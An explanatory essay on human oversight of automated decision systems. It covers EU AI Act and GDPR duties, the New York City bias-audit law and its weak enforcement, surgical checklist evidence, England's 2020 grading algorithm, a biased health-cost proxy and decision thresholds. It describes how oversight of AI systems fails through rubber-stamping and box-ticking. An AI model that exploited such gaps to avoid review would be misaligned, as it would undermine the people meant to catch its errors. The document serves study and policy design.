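# Meaningful human oversight of AI: design, data quality, outcome testing and redress, compared with checklist compliance

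## What human oversight of AI means and what the law requires

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate work of people assigned to monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce harm. Employers, banks, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to score, rank or make decisions about people, and lawmakers in the European Union and the United Kingdom have written human involvement into the rules for these uses. Lawmakers have been much clearer that someone must be involved than about what that person must achieve.

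*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of an employer that asks job applicants to record video answers to interview questions. One software module transcribes the answers. Another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants and their responses, produces a suitability score from 0 to 100 per cent, which a hiring manager uses to decide whom to invite. Poor audio makes the transcription less accurate, especially when the applicant's first language is not English. As a result, a well-qualified applicant with a cheap microphone can get a low score and be rejected.

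At least six people could have changed that result. A designer chose to score transcripts, and could have made the software withhold a score whenever the audio was bad. A data team picked the 1,000 earlier applicants. A tester could have compared the scores of native and non-native speakers before launch. The hiring manager could have watched the video herself. She is the reviewer, meaning the person who checks individual outputs and can change them. Her manager decides how many applications she must review in an afternoon, and may have the power to switch the system off. If the employer has an appeal officer, that officer sees the case last, and only if the applicant complains.

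The designer, the data team and the tester may well work for different companies. Under EU law, the provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market, while the deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. Their duties differ, and a fault that starts with one can easily show up at the other.

### Meaningful and effective oversight

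The test in UK data protection law is whether human involvement is "meaningful", while the EU's AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee certain systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines the two words separately in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It calls oversight meaningful when a person takes an active part that improves the quality of the decisions, and has the power and position to monitor the system in substance. A procedural formality or symbolic gesture does not count. It calls oversight effective when it tangibly improves outcomes by preventing or reducing harm, promoting fairness, and making decisions better and more accountable.

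These definitions overlap, since better decisions figure in both. A sharper distinction is more useful. Oversight is meaningful when people can and do influence the result, and effective when it measurably reduces harm or error compared with having no oversight. Oversight can be meaningful without being effective. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI system recommends "invite" or "reject" for 1,000 applicants and gets 100 of them wrong. The hiring manager reverses 80 recommendations, of which 40 were wrong and 40 were right. She clearly influences the results, but the employer still makes 100 wrong decisions, as many as it would have made without her.

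Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Their framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany that brought together computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. Under their definition, one or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has to assign the role to named people and train them for it. The group would judge how effective oversight is by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

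They also distinguish three grades of effectiveness, each more demanding than the one before:

- **Handover:** a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence.
- **Error detection:** a person notices a bad output and decides whether to override it.
- **Synergy:** people reject the wrong outputs and accept the right ones, up to the point where the human and the machine together do better than either alone.

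The manager in the invented example detects errors but does not reach synergy. An employer would need to count her mistaken overrides as well as her correct ones to know which grade it has achieved.

### Real-time, systemic and compliance oversight

The Dagstuhl group argues that effective oversight often needs at least three layers, which differ in what people watch and what they can change.

Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. In the hiring case, this is the hiring manager's job. A warning tool shows her the audio quality and word error rate of each transcript, and she can set the score aside and assess the applicant independently. Systemic oversight deals with patterns across many cases. A technician watches a dashboard of benchmarks and fairness metrics for shifts in the ratings of different groups of applicants, and can stop the scoring module. Compliance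 oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. Compliance officers examine problems reported by people in the other layers, judge whether they are fairness issues, and can also stop the module and suggest repairs.

Compliance oversight in this sense is defined by the power to make someone else fix the system, and has little to do with filling in forms. In the group's medical example, a hospital compliance officer reads patient reports and orders that a model be retrained.

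Information is supposed to move between the layers. A hiring manager who keeps seeing garbled transcripts should tell the technician, who can find out whether the trouble affects one microphone or a whole group of applicants. The group found a weakness in this arrangement when it wrote up the hiring case. Two people formally held oversight duties, and each might assume the other was dealing with a problem. The hiring case and its companions on air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis are design exercises. They show that writing the roles down exposes gaps, but they do not measure whether three layers prevent more harm than one.

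### In the loop and on the loop

Older terms classify human involvement by position. A "human in the loop" takes part in each decision, while a "human on the loop" supervises from outside. People use these terms loosely, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes defining them by a causal test instead, based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision results, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the decision goes ahead but the person could have prevented or changed it, the person is on the loop and works as a switch. Baum and Laux also belong to the Dagstuhl group, so the two papers are not independent.

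With the same software and the same manager, the hiring system could run in two ways. The manager is a gate if no rejection goes out until she clicks "confirm", and a switch if rejections go out automatically at midnight unless she stops them. Baum and Laux point out that these roles differ in kind, although they are neighbouring steps on a common scale of automation levels, where the computer acts if the human approves at one step and allows a limited time for a veto at the next.

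Baum and Laux argue that requiring human approval for every decision is not necessarily the safer design. A person who clicks "approve" on every case without judging any of them is causally necessary to each decision but provides no oversight. Under their definition, an overseer must be systematically prepared, and in a position to monitor consciously and to intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. A supervisor on the loop who meets those conditions may protect people better than a clerk who approves everything.

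The EDPS describes a similar real case. In 2017, Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS concludes that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should presume that decisions are automated and oversee the system as though it were acting alone.

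Baum and Laux also hold that oversight belongs by definition to the on-the-loop role. This is a proposal about terminology, and one can accept the point about rubber-stamping without it. They allow that one person may hold both roles. The hiring manager, for example, uses the score to pick candidates and is also supposed to notice when it is wrong. They treat this as a conflict to design around, for instance by giving somebody at the systemic or compliance layer a view independent of hers.

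### Data protection law: the GDPR and the UK's Articles 22A to 22D

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where an organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can at least obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the outcome.

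The article can apply earlier in a decision process than its wording suggests. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, which Baum and Laux cite, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. An organisation that only supplies a score may therefore count as making the decision.

The UK has replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026. The new articles add the word "meaningful" to the law by defining a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, sets out the safeguards that organisations must provide for these decisions. They must give people information about the decision and let them make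 representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The UK now generally permits such decisions with safeguards, whereas EU law forbids them subject to exceptions. The UK keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

Under both regimes, these particular rights apply if the hiring manager only clicks to approve, but not if she really considers each application, because the decision is then not solely automated. This gives an employer a reason to overstate her role, and regulators have responded with criteria for telling a real review from a token one.

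### The EU AI Act: Articles 9, 10, 14 and 26

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates systems rather than decisions. It places its heavier duties on two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first is systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. The second is AI in products, such as medical devices, that are covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

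Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, test the system, and remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible before using other controls. Article 10 requires providers to train and test on data sets that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and to examine them for biases that could lead to discrimination.

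Article 14 deals with human oversight itself. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. They either build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 14(4) lists what the assigned overseers must be enabled to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

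- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it;
- interpret the output correctly, with whatever tools and methods are available;
- decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
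- intervene in the system's operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

An inspector can confirm fairly quickly that a stop button exists, but will find it much harder to establish whether an overseer understands the system's limits or remains aware of a bias in her own thinking.

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, such as live face recognition. Two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law.

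Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the copy of the provision published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Deployers must also monitor the system in operation and, where they control the input data, make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

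None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed them (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered through the product laws in Annex I. Legislators said they postponed the duties because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not in place on time.

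The same law has a grace period that could matter as much as the new dates. If a provider puts the video-interview system on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The provider can even keep selling more units of the same type and model. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

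### Why the moment of decision comes too late for some faults

The EDPS concentrates on real-time oversight and calls it potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. Retraining a hiring model later does nothing for an applicant the employer has already rejected. Baum and Laux similarly point out that periodic reviews after the event can change only future decisions.

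But the hiring manager can correct only the errors she can see. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that bad transcription takes eight points off the scores of non-native speakers, and that the employer invites everybody who scores 70 or more. An applicant who deserved 75 gets 67, and the manager cannot tell that score from an accurate 67. Somebody could find the gap by comparing several hundred scores by first language, but that is not her job and she probably lacks the data. The warning tool in the Dagstuhl example would help her, but only because a designer thought to build it.

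A fault in the training data can be even harder for her to spot. If past recruiters undervalued certain applicants, a model trained on their choices may do the same, and a manager who learned the job in the same firm may find its scores sensible. She also has little to work with if the system has already narrowed the field. The EDPS notes that a recommendation often rests on a chain of intermediate steps that the system has already taken, so the person at the end chooses among options it has framed. Even when she catches an error, her override corrects only that application, and the same fault will affect the next applicant with a poor microphone.

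Article 14(2) of the AI Act directs human oversight in particular at risks that "persist despite the application of other requirements". Those requirements include the work on design and data in Articles 9 and 10. Oversight during use supplements this work by catching the risks that remain.

England's 2020 exam grades show the effect of a fault in a system's design. The regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades using each school's past performance. According to the EDPS, about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students fared worst. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. A reviewer with full authority over individual grades could have corrected some of them, but the decision to let a school's history affect a student's result would still have stood.

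## Why passing a compliance checklist does not show that oversight works

An employer that has to show effective human oversight of its video-interview system could check off the required measures it has in place, or it could have its hiring managers use the system for an afternoon and count how many bad scores they catch. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, place these two approaches, checklist assessment and empirical testing, at opposite ends of a range of ways to test compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act. Their short position paper reports no data collection, but it explains the trade-off well. Empirical testing directly addresses the purpose of the law, which a checklist can miss, but it requires far more resources.

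### What a "yes" proves

Langer and colleagues give three sample checklist items, each closely based on Article 14: the overseer has been made aware of her tendency to over-trust AI outputs, she has received adequate training on the system's capacities and limitations, and the system has a stop button.

A "yes" to the checklist item on over-trust shows that someone told the hiring manager about automation bias. But under Article 14 she should remain aware of it, even late in the afternoon with forty applications left to review. The "yes" does not show whether she accepts fewer wrong scores than she did before she was told.

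An assessor can confirm from the records that the person overseeing the system attended a training course, and maybe that she passed a quiz at the end. But the checklist item requires "adequate" training, and training is adequate if it enables her to understand the system's limits, for example to recognise when a transcript is too garbled to support a score. An assessor who ticks the box based on these records has only assumed that the training gave her this understanding.

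The stop button is the strongest of the three, because the assessor can test it by pressing it. The assessor still doesn't know whether the manager may press it without first calling a director, whether the manager would recognise when to press it, or what would happen to the applications in the queue.

So an employer can truthfully answer "yes" three times on its checklist whether its manager catches 5 out of 50 wrong scores or 45 (these figures are invented).

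### What testing adds and what it costs

In the empirical approach, overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers notice bad outputs, step in when they should and override correctly. Researchers can also compare designs, for instance by giving two groups of managers different explanations of the same scores and seeing which group catches more errors.

Testing whether oversight works takes people who know how to run studies with human subjects, and most employers do not have them. Results from one workplace may not hold in another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests, and a software update or a change of staff could invalidate an old result.

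Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for instance by testing empirically when a checklist gives an unclear result. That would miss some of the worst cases, because the three items above can produce clear results while oversight is failing. The harm a missed error could do seems a better guide to where an organisation should spend its testing budget.

Even with more money, an organisation can count missed errors only if somebody knows which outputs were wrong. That is easy to tell for a transcript but much harder for a score that may be unfair, because fairness has several definitions and no system can satisfy all of them at once. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards virtually any arrangement could pass as compliant, and that an organisation can always explain in hindsight why its own was the best possible.

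### How a procedure takes the place of its purpose

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, gave one explanation of how this happens in his 1997 book *The Audit Society*. He wanted to know why auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. An auditor cannot readily judge the quality of a hospital's care, so she checks that the hospital has its own procedures for controlling quality and that staff have signed the forms. The hospital learns to produce what auditors can examine. Power called such audits "rituals of verification" because they reassure outsiders whether or not care has improved.

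He saw two ways for this to go wrong. Staff may keep the paperwork separate from the real work, so that only the files change, or they may start working towards whatever the auditor counts. Human oversight is vulnerable to both. If an employer tells managers to open every file, the log can show that they opened and confirmed every application, but an auditor reading it cannot tell whether they considered any of them.

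The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left much unclear about what employers had to do to comply. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at the University of California, Berkeley, called these symbolic structures because they signal attention to the law whether or not they reduce discrimination. Some do reduce it. But Edelman argued that personnel managers and lawyers come to treat having an office or a policy as compliance. Judges then defer to these structures without examining whether they work, which lets the organisations being regulated help decide what the law means.

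Power's account depends on what a checker can see, and Edelman's depends on who decides what a vague rule means. New York City's law on hiring tools gives some evidence on both, because it requires an annual audit but leaves employers to work out whether they need one.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the city has enforced since July 2023, allows employers to screen candidates with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

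The auditor must calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. The summary must also state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or ethnicity was unknown.

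The required calculations do not cover age, disability or first language, and they do not test whether a high score predicts good work. The law could cover the video-interview system's suitability score, but the city's rules exclude tools that only transcribe interviews, and that system's fault begins in transcription. The calculations would reveal a gap between native and non-native speakers only to the extent that language correlates with ethnicity. An employer may also rely on an audit that pools data from several employers, as long as it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. These employers need not be hiring for the same kind of job, so a tool that performs badly at one of them could look fine in the pooled results.

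The law sets no pass mark for audited tools. The city's rules illustrate the impact ratio with an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". It scores 75 per cent of Hispanic men above the median and 25 per cent of Asian women, which gives the women an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer that published these results would have met the audit requirement. The city's guidance confirms that the law requires no specific action in response to a result, although ordinary discrimination laws still apply and a different agency enforces the city's own. Candidates may also request an alternative selection process, but the rules do not require employers to provide one.

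Employers can also conclude that the law does not cover them. It applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules narrow this to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weighs a tool's score equally with a CV and a reference is exempt, but would be covered if it gave the same tool's score slightly more weight. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, calls this a loophole and says employers can properly treat themselves as exempt as long as human managers play the predominant role. The employer itself judges whether there is enough human involvement to exempt it from the audit.

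### What researchers and the State Comptroller found

In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. The documents were only slightly more common among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, where the researchers found 14 audits and 12 notices. A wider search by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found 116 public audits by November 2024.

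These numbers do not establish mass evasion. An employer without a published audit might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might have commissioned an audit and not published it, and outsiders cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that the absence of a document is no evidence of a breach. Their sample also leaned towards professional jobs because most of it came from firms that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

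Edelman's account fits the rule on scope quite well. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 wrote that the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime, partly because it leaves key terms unclear. The last step in Edelman's account, in which judges defer to the employers' reading, had not happened when Wright and colleagues wrote, because there was no case law yet.

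Employers with bad results have a strong reason not to publish them. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. Of the 386 published impact ratios they collected, only nine fell below 0.8, the rule-of-thumb threshold for closer scrutiny in US discrimination practice. That may be because the tools are fair, or because employers with worse results did not publish.

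Power's account fits this case less well. A ritual of verification should produce a lot of paperwork, but the students found very little. The audit is also more substantive than a file of signed procedures because it reports how different groups fared.

The city's enforcement looks more like the ritual he described. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The department had an enforcement workbook for its reviews but did not use it. It also relied on complaints to start its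 investigations, yet when the Comptroller's staff rang the city's hotline with questions about hiring tools, 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department.

The Comptroller's count, though higher, also covers only compliance with the audit law. An employer could pass both reviews and still use a tool like the one in the "culture fit" example. The department has since agreed to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate, and it should learn more from these than from the published summaries. It also has more money and staff than before, and algorithmic decision-making is among its new commissioner's early priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026).

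### The case for checklists

Checklists are still useful. They cost little, and an inspector can apply the same one to a hundred employers and compare the answers. They give small firms without a compliance department a definite list of things to do, whereas a bare duty to be "effective" might leave those firms guessing or deter them from using AI. A checklist also sets a common minimum, and a "no" is much more informative than a "yes". For example, if nobody has the power to override the score, the assessor can stop there, because no experiment would show that the oversight works.

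Checklists also protect people against forgetting, and the best evidence on this comes from surgery. In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item checklist for operating theatres. It was meant to remind teams of crucial information they might overlook and to get them talking, according to *Implementation of World Health Organization behaviorally anchored rating scale and checklist utilization*. A surgical team goes through the list during the operation, while it can still act on the answers, whereas a compliance assessor usually arrives long after the decisions have been made. The surgical evidence is therefore most relevant to checklists that a reviewer uses while deciding a case, but it also shows what can happen when an authority makes a promising checklist compulsory.

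### Two studies of the surgical checklist

Haynes and colleagues published the first multi-country study in 2009. They followed nearly 7,700 patients at eight hospitals in eight cities, in rich and poor countries, and compared those treated before the checklist was introduced with those treated afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent and complications from 11 to 7 per cent, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World*. Outcomes improved even though teams did not complete every item.

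Ontario then encouraged all its hospitals to adopt checklists and made their use mandatory, which let researchers repeat the comparison on a much larger scale. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) asked hospitals when they had adopted a checklist and took the outcomes from administrative records. They compared a three-month period before adoption with one after it at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 procedures in each period. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant.

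Several factors, alone or together, could explain the difference. The first study may have overstated the benefit because it had no control group. Its estimate of the checklist's effect therefore includes any other improvements at the eight hospitals during the study, including any caused by the researchers' presence.

Ontario also had less room to improve. Its surgical death rate before the checklist was lower than the rate in the first study after it, although the mix of operations differed. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, a study of a Chilean teaching hospital, reported almost 30 per cent lower odds of death with the checklist. Its authors suggest that the checklist may help most where care has not yet reached a high standard.

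The teams may also not have used the checklist as intended. *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (The Hospitalist, 2014) reports the doubts of Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote an editorial to accompany the Ontario study. A hospital under a mandate has a strong incentive to report full use. Urbach and colleagues had adoption dates and death records, which could not show whether a team had stopped and talked through the list or a nurse had ticked the boxes alone.

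Three months may also be too short for a change in habits to show. Scottish hospitals introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme. The review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that researchers there linked the checklist to a 36.6 per cent relative fall in surgical deaths, with no similar trend among non-surgical patients. That comparison group makes the Scottish result harder to dismiss than the 2009 one, though other parts of the programme may explain some of the fall.

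The Ontario result is compatible with anything from a fall of about a fifth in the odds of death to a slight rise, so the checklist may have had a modest benefit there, but not a near-halving of deaths like the one in 2009. The two studies do not show how much of the difference between their results comes from half-hearted use. Ontario does show that an authority can get a proven checklist into about a hundred hospitals and see no clear improvement within three months. Researchers have since developed a scale for rating how well a team carries out the checklist, which could not be judged from the adoption dates.

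### Questions to put beside the checklist

An assessor of AI oversight can do something similar with little extra work by adding a second question to each checklist item. The examples below use the video-interview system.

| Stage | Checklist item | Question that tests its substance |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The system has a stop button. | Who can press it without asking permission, and what happens to waiting applications when they do? |
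| Data | The provider has documented its training data. | Has anyone compared a sample of transcripts with the recordings, including those of non-native speakers? |
| Outcomes | The employer has published a bias audit within the past year. | What did the employer change because of the results? |
| Review | Managers have had training on automation bias. | How many wrong scores do they catch, and how many correct ones do they overturn? |
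| Appeal | Rejected applicants receive instructions for appealing. | How many appeals change the decision, and does anyone look for other applicants with the same problem? |

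## Human choices when a system is designed

Before a reviewer sees any output, other people have decided whether to build the system, what it should predict, which measurable quantity to use as a proxy for what they want to know, where to set the threshold for acting, which cases to send to a person and what that person will see. A senior manager's signature on the finished design confirms acceptance but is weak evidence that anyone considered an alternative.

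### Whether to build at all

When the pandemic closed England's schools in March 2020, the exams regulator, Ofqual, advised ministers to hold socially distanced exams. Its second choice was to delay the exams, and its third was to issue calculated grades. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs that the government cancelled the exams without consulting Ofqual again (House of Commons Education Committee, *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services*, 2020). On 31 March the education secretary directed Ofqual to issue calculated grades with a distribution similar to previous years'.

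That direction settled most of the design. Teachers' assessments tend to be generous, so someone had to lower them, and a statistical model was the obvious way to do it. In *Ofqual advisor*, Jo-Anne Baird, an assessment researcher who advised Ofqual, told Clarke that putting control of grade inflation first was a political decision. *Knowledge, Expertise and Policy in the Examinations crisis in England*, a study by Ozga, Baird and colleagues based on 16 interviews, quotes an official who made the same point: with that as the main aim, "you end up with an algorithm".

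Ofqual tested 11 models on how well each predicted the 2019 results, and chose the most accurate. By technical standards this is a good record of alternatives, but all 11 served the same aim. A fuller record would have compared the chosen model with an option that needed no model, such as a teacher's certificate that did not imitate an exam grade, and noted who would lose under each. Ofqual did consider such a certificate at the start.

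The person who will answer for the results should make this decision. In 2020, that was the minister. The Office for Statistics Regulation's review of the affair, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, recommends clearly separating the roles of commissioner and developer, and having commissioners regularly check whether the model still meets the aim. Developers have a responsibility too. Ofqual later acknowledged that it could have rejected the minister's direction, but had judged that going ahead was best for students.

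Someone signing off the algorithm on the basis of Ofqual's equality checks would have found little wrong, because the gaps in final grades between groups of students were close to those of earlier years. Yet at grade C and above, the difference between teachers' grades and the algorithm's was 10.42 per cent for poorer students and 8.34 per cent for better-off ones, according to figures the committee's chair put to Ofqual. Both can be true because returning everyone to the historical pattern lowers grades more for a group whose teachers had predicted a greater improvement on earlier years. The checks tested only whether old gaps had widened, so they left open whether a student's grade should depend on those gaps at all.

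### What to predict, and which proxy to use

US hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose patients. Ideally the software would predict who will benefit most, but that is hard to estimate. Hospitals therefore assume that the sickest patients will benefit most, and developers commonly measure sickness by next year's health spending.

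Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues tested one widely used algorithm of this kind in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and included each patient's risk score and later costs and health.

The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile, where patients qualified automatically for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same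 number of conditions, so an accurate forecast of spending understated how ill Black patients were. The researchers attribute the difference in cost to barriers in getting care and to the way the health system treats Black patients.

The researchers then trained three new models that differed only in their target and compared the patients each model placed in its top 3 per cent.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the highest-risk group | Share of all costs that group accounted for |
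|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group, though that group accounted for somewhat less spending. The study's more famous figure, a rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a separate simulation. In it, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. All these results come from past records, so they do not show whether anybody's health would have improved. The manufacturer found the same bias in a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Working with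 the researchers, it reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure by predicting a combination of cost and illness.

Human review at the end of the process did little to increase the share of Black patients enrolled. The hospital prompted doctors to consider patients who scored above the 55th percentile, and the doctors could use their own judgment. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that used only the score. That difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the same number of patients by predicted illness would have raised the share to 29.2 per cent.

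Clinicians and the managers who run such a programme should choose the target, with data scientists telling them what the records can support. The best evidence that they considered alternatives would be a table like the one above, with a row for each candidate target and the people it would select. A conventional sign-off could have passed the model after confirming that it excluded race and predicted costs accurately. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it measured accuracy by how well they predicted costs.

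A proxy can mislead even if every record behind it is correct, and errors in the records add to the problem. The employer in the video-interview example would have to choose between recruiters' past decisions, which it has on file, and later job performance, which it would have to collect data on.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a benefits agency has a model that estimates the probability *p* that a claim is fraudulent, and the agency must either accuse the claimant or leave the claim alone. Correct decisions cost nothing. A false positive (accusing an honest claimant) costs C_FP, and a false negative (missing a fraud) costs C_FN. The expected costs are:

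- accuse: (1 − *p*) × C_FP
- leave alone: *p* × C_FN

The agency should accuse when the first is no larger than the second:

(1 − *p*) × C_FP ≤ *p* × C_FN

Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP ≤ *p* × (C_FP + C_FN), and so

***p* ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)**

This is the two-outcome case of a rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. The threshold is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9 if a false accusation is nine times as costly as a missed fraud, and 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 if the two are equally costly.

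An agency might have 1,000 claims, each with a 0.6 probability of fraud (invented figures). Accusing everybody would mean accusing about 400 honest people, and accusing nobody would mean missing about 600 frauds. If the agency considers a false accusation as bad as a missed fraud, it should accuse everybody, since 400 is less than 600. If it considers a false accusation nine times as bad, the same model and claims should lead it to accuse nobody, because the 400 false accusations would count as much as 3,600 missed frauds.

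Engineers can estimate how much money a typical fraud loses, and perhaps how often an accused person falls into debt, but they cannot work out from data how many missed frauds are as bad as one false accusation. The two errors also harm different parties, since the agency loses the money and the claimant suffers the accusation. An engineer who leaves the threshold at 0.5 has treated the errors as equally bad, maybe without noticing. That threshold is the default in scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and the library's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* warns that it is probably not the best choice. Its example uses German credit data in which lending to a bad risk costs five times as much as turning away a good one. By the formula, the lender should refuse anybody with more than a one-in-six chance of being a bad risk. An applicant who is 80 per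 cent likely to be a good risk would therefore be refused, and might well weigh the two errors differently.

The head of the agency or a minister should therefore set the cost ratio, after hearing from claimants. Engineers should show how many people would fall on each side of several possible thresholds, and check that about nine in ten claims given a 0.9 probability of fraud are fraudulent. The formula fails if the probabilities are not accurate in this way, and it cannot be applied directly to a suitability score of 70, which is not a probability. The record should give the ratio and the reasons for it, because a reader can't tell from a form marked "threshold 0.5, approved" whether anyone considered the threshold or just left it at the default.

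The exam algorithm involved a similar judgment. Taylor asked MPs to imagine 1,000 students who each have an 80 per cent chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would underperform in the exam and get a B. Giving each student the most likely grade would produce 1,000 As, so keeping the national distribution steady would mean giving about 200 students a B without an exam. Ofqual used teachers' rankings to help decide which students got the lower grades.

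### Which cases go to a person

The EDPS points out that a system may continue processing an unusual case, even when it registers high uncertainty, if it has no explicit mechanism for handing the case to a person. In its example, a welfare system should alert an official when a claimant's income records conflict with the declared income, or when there is undocumented hardship.

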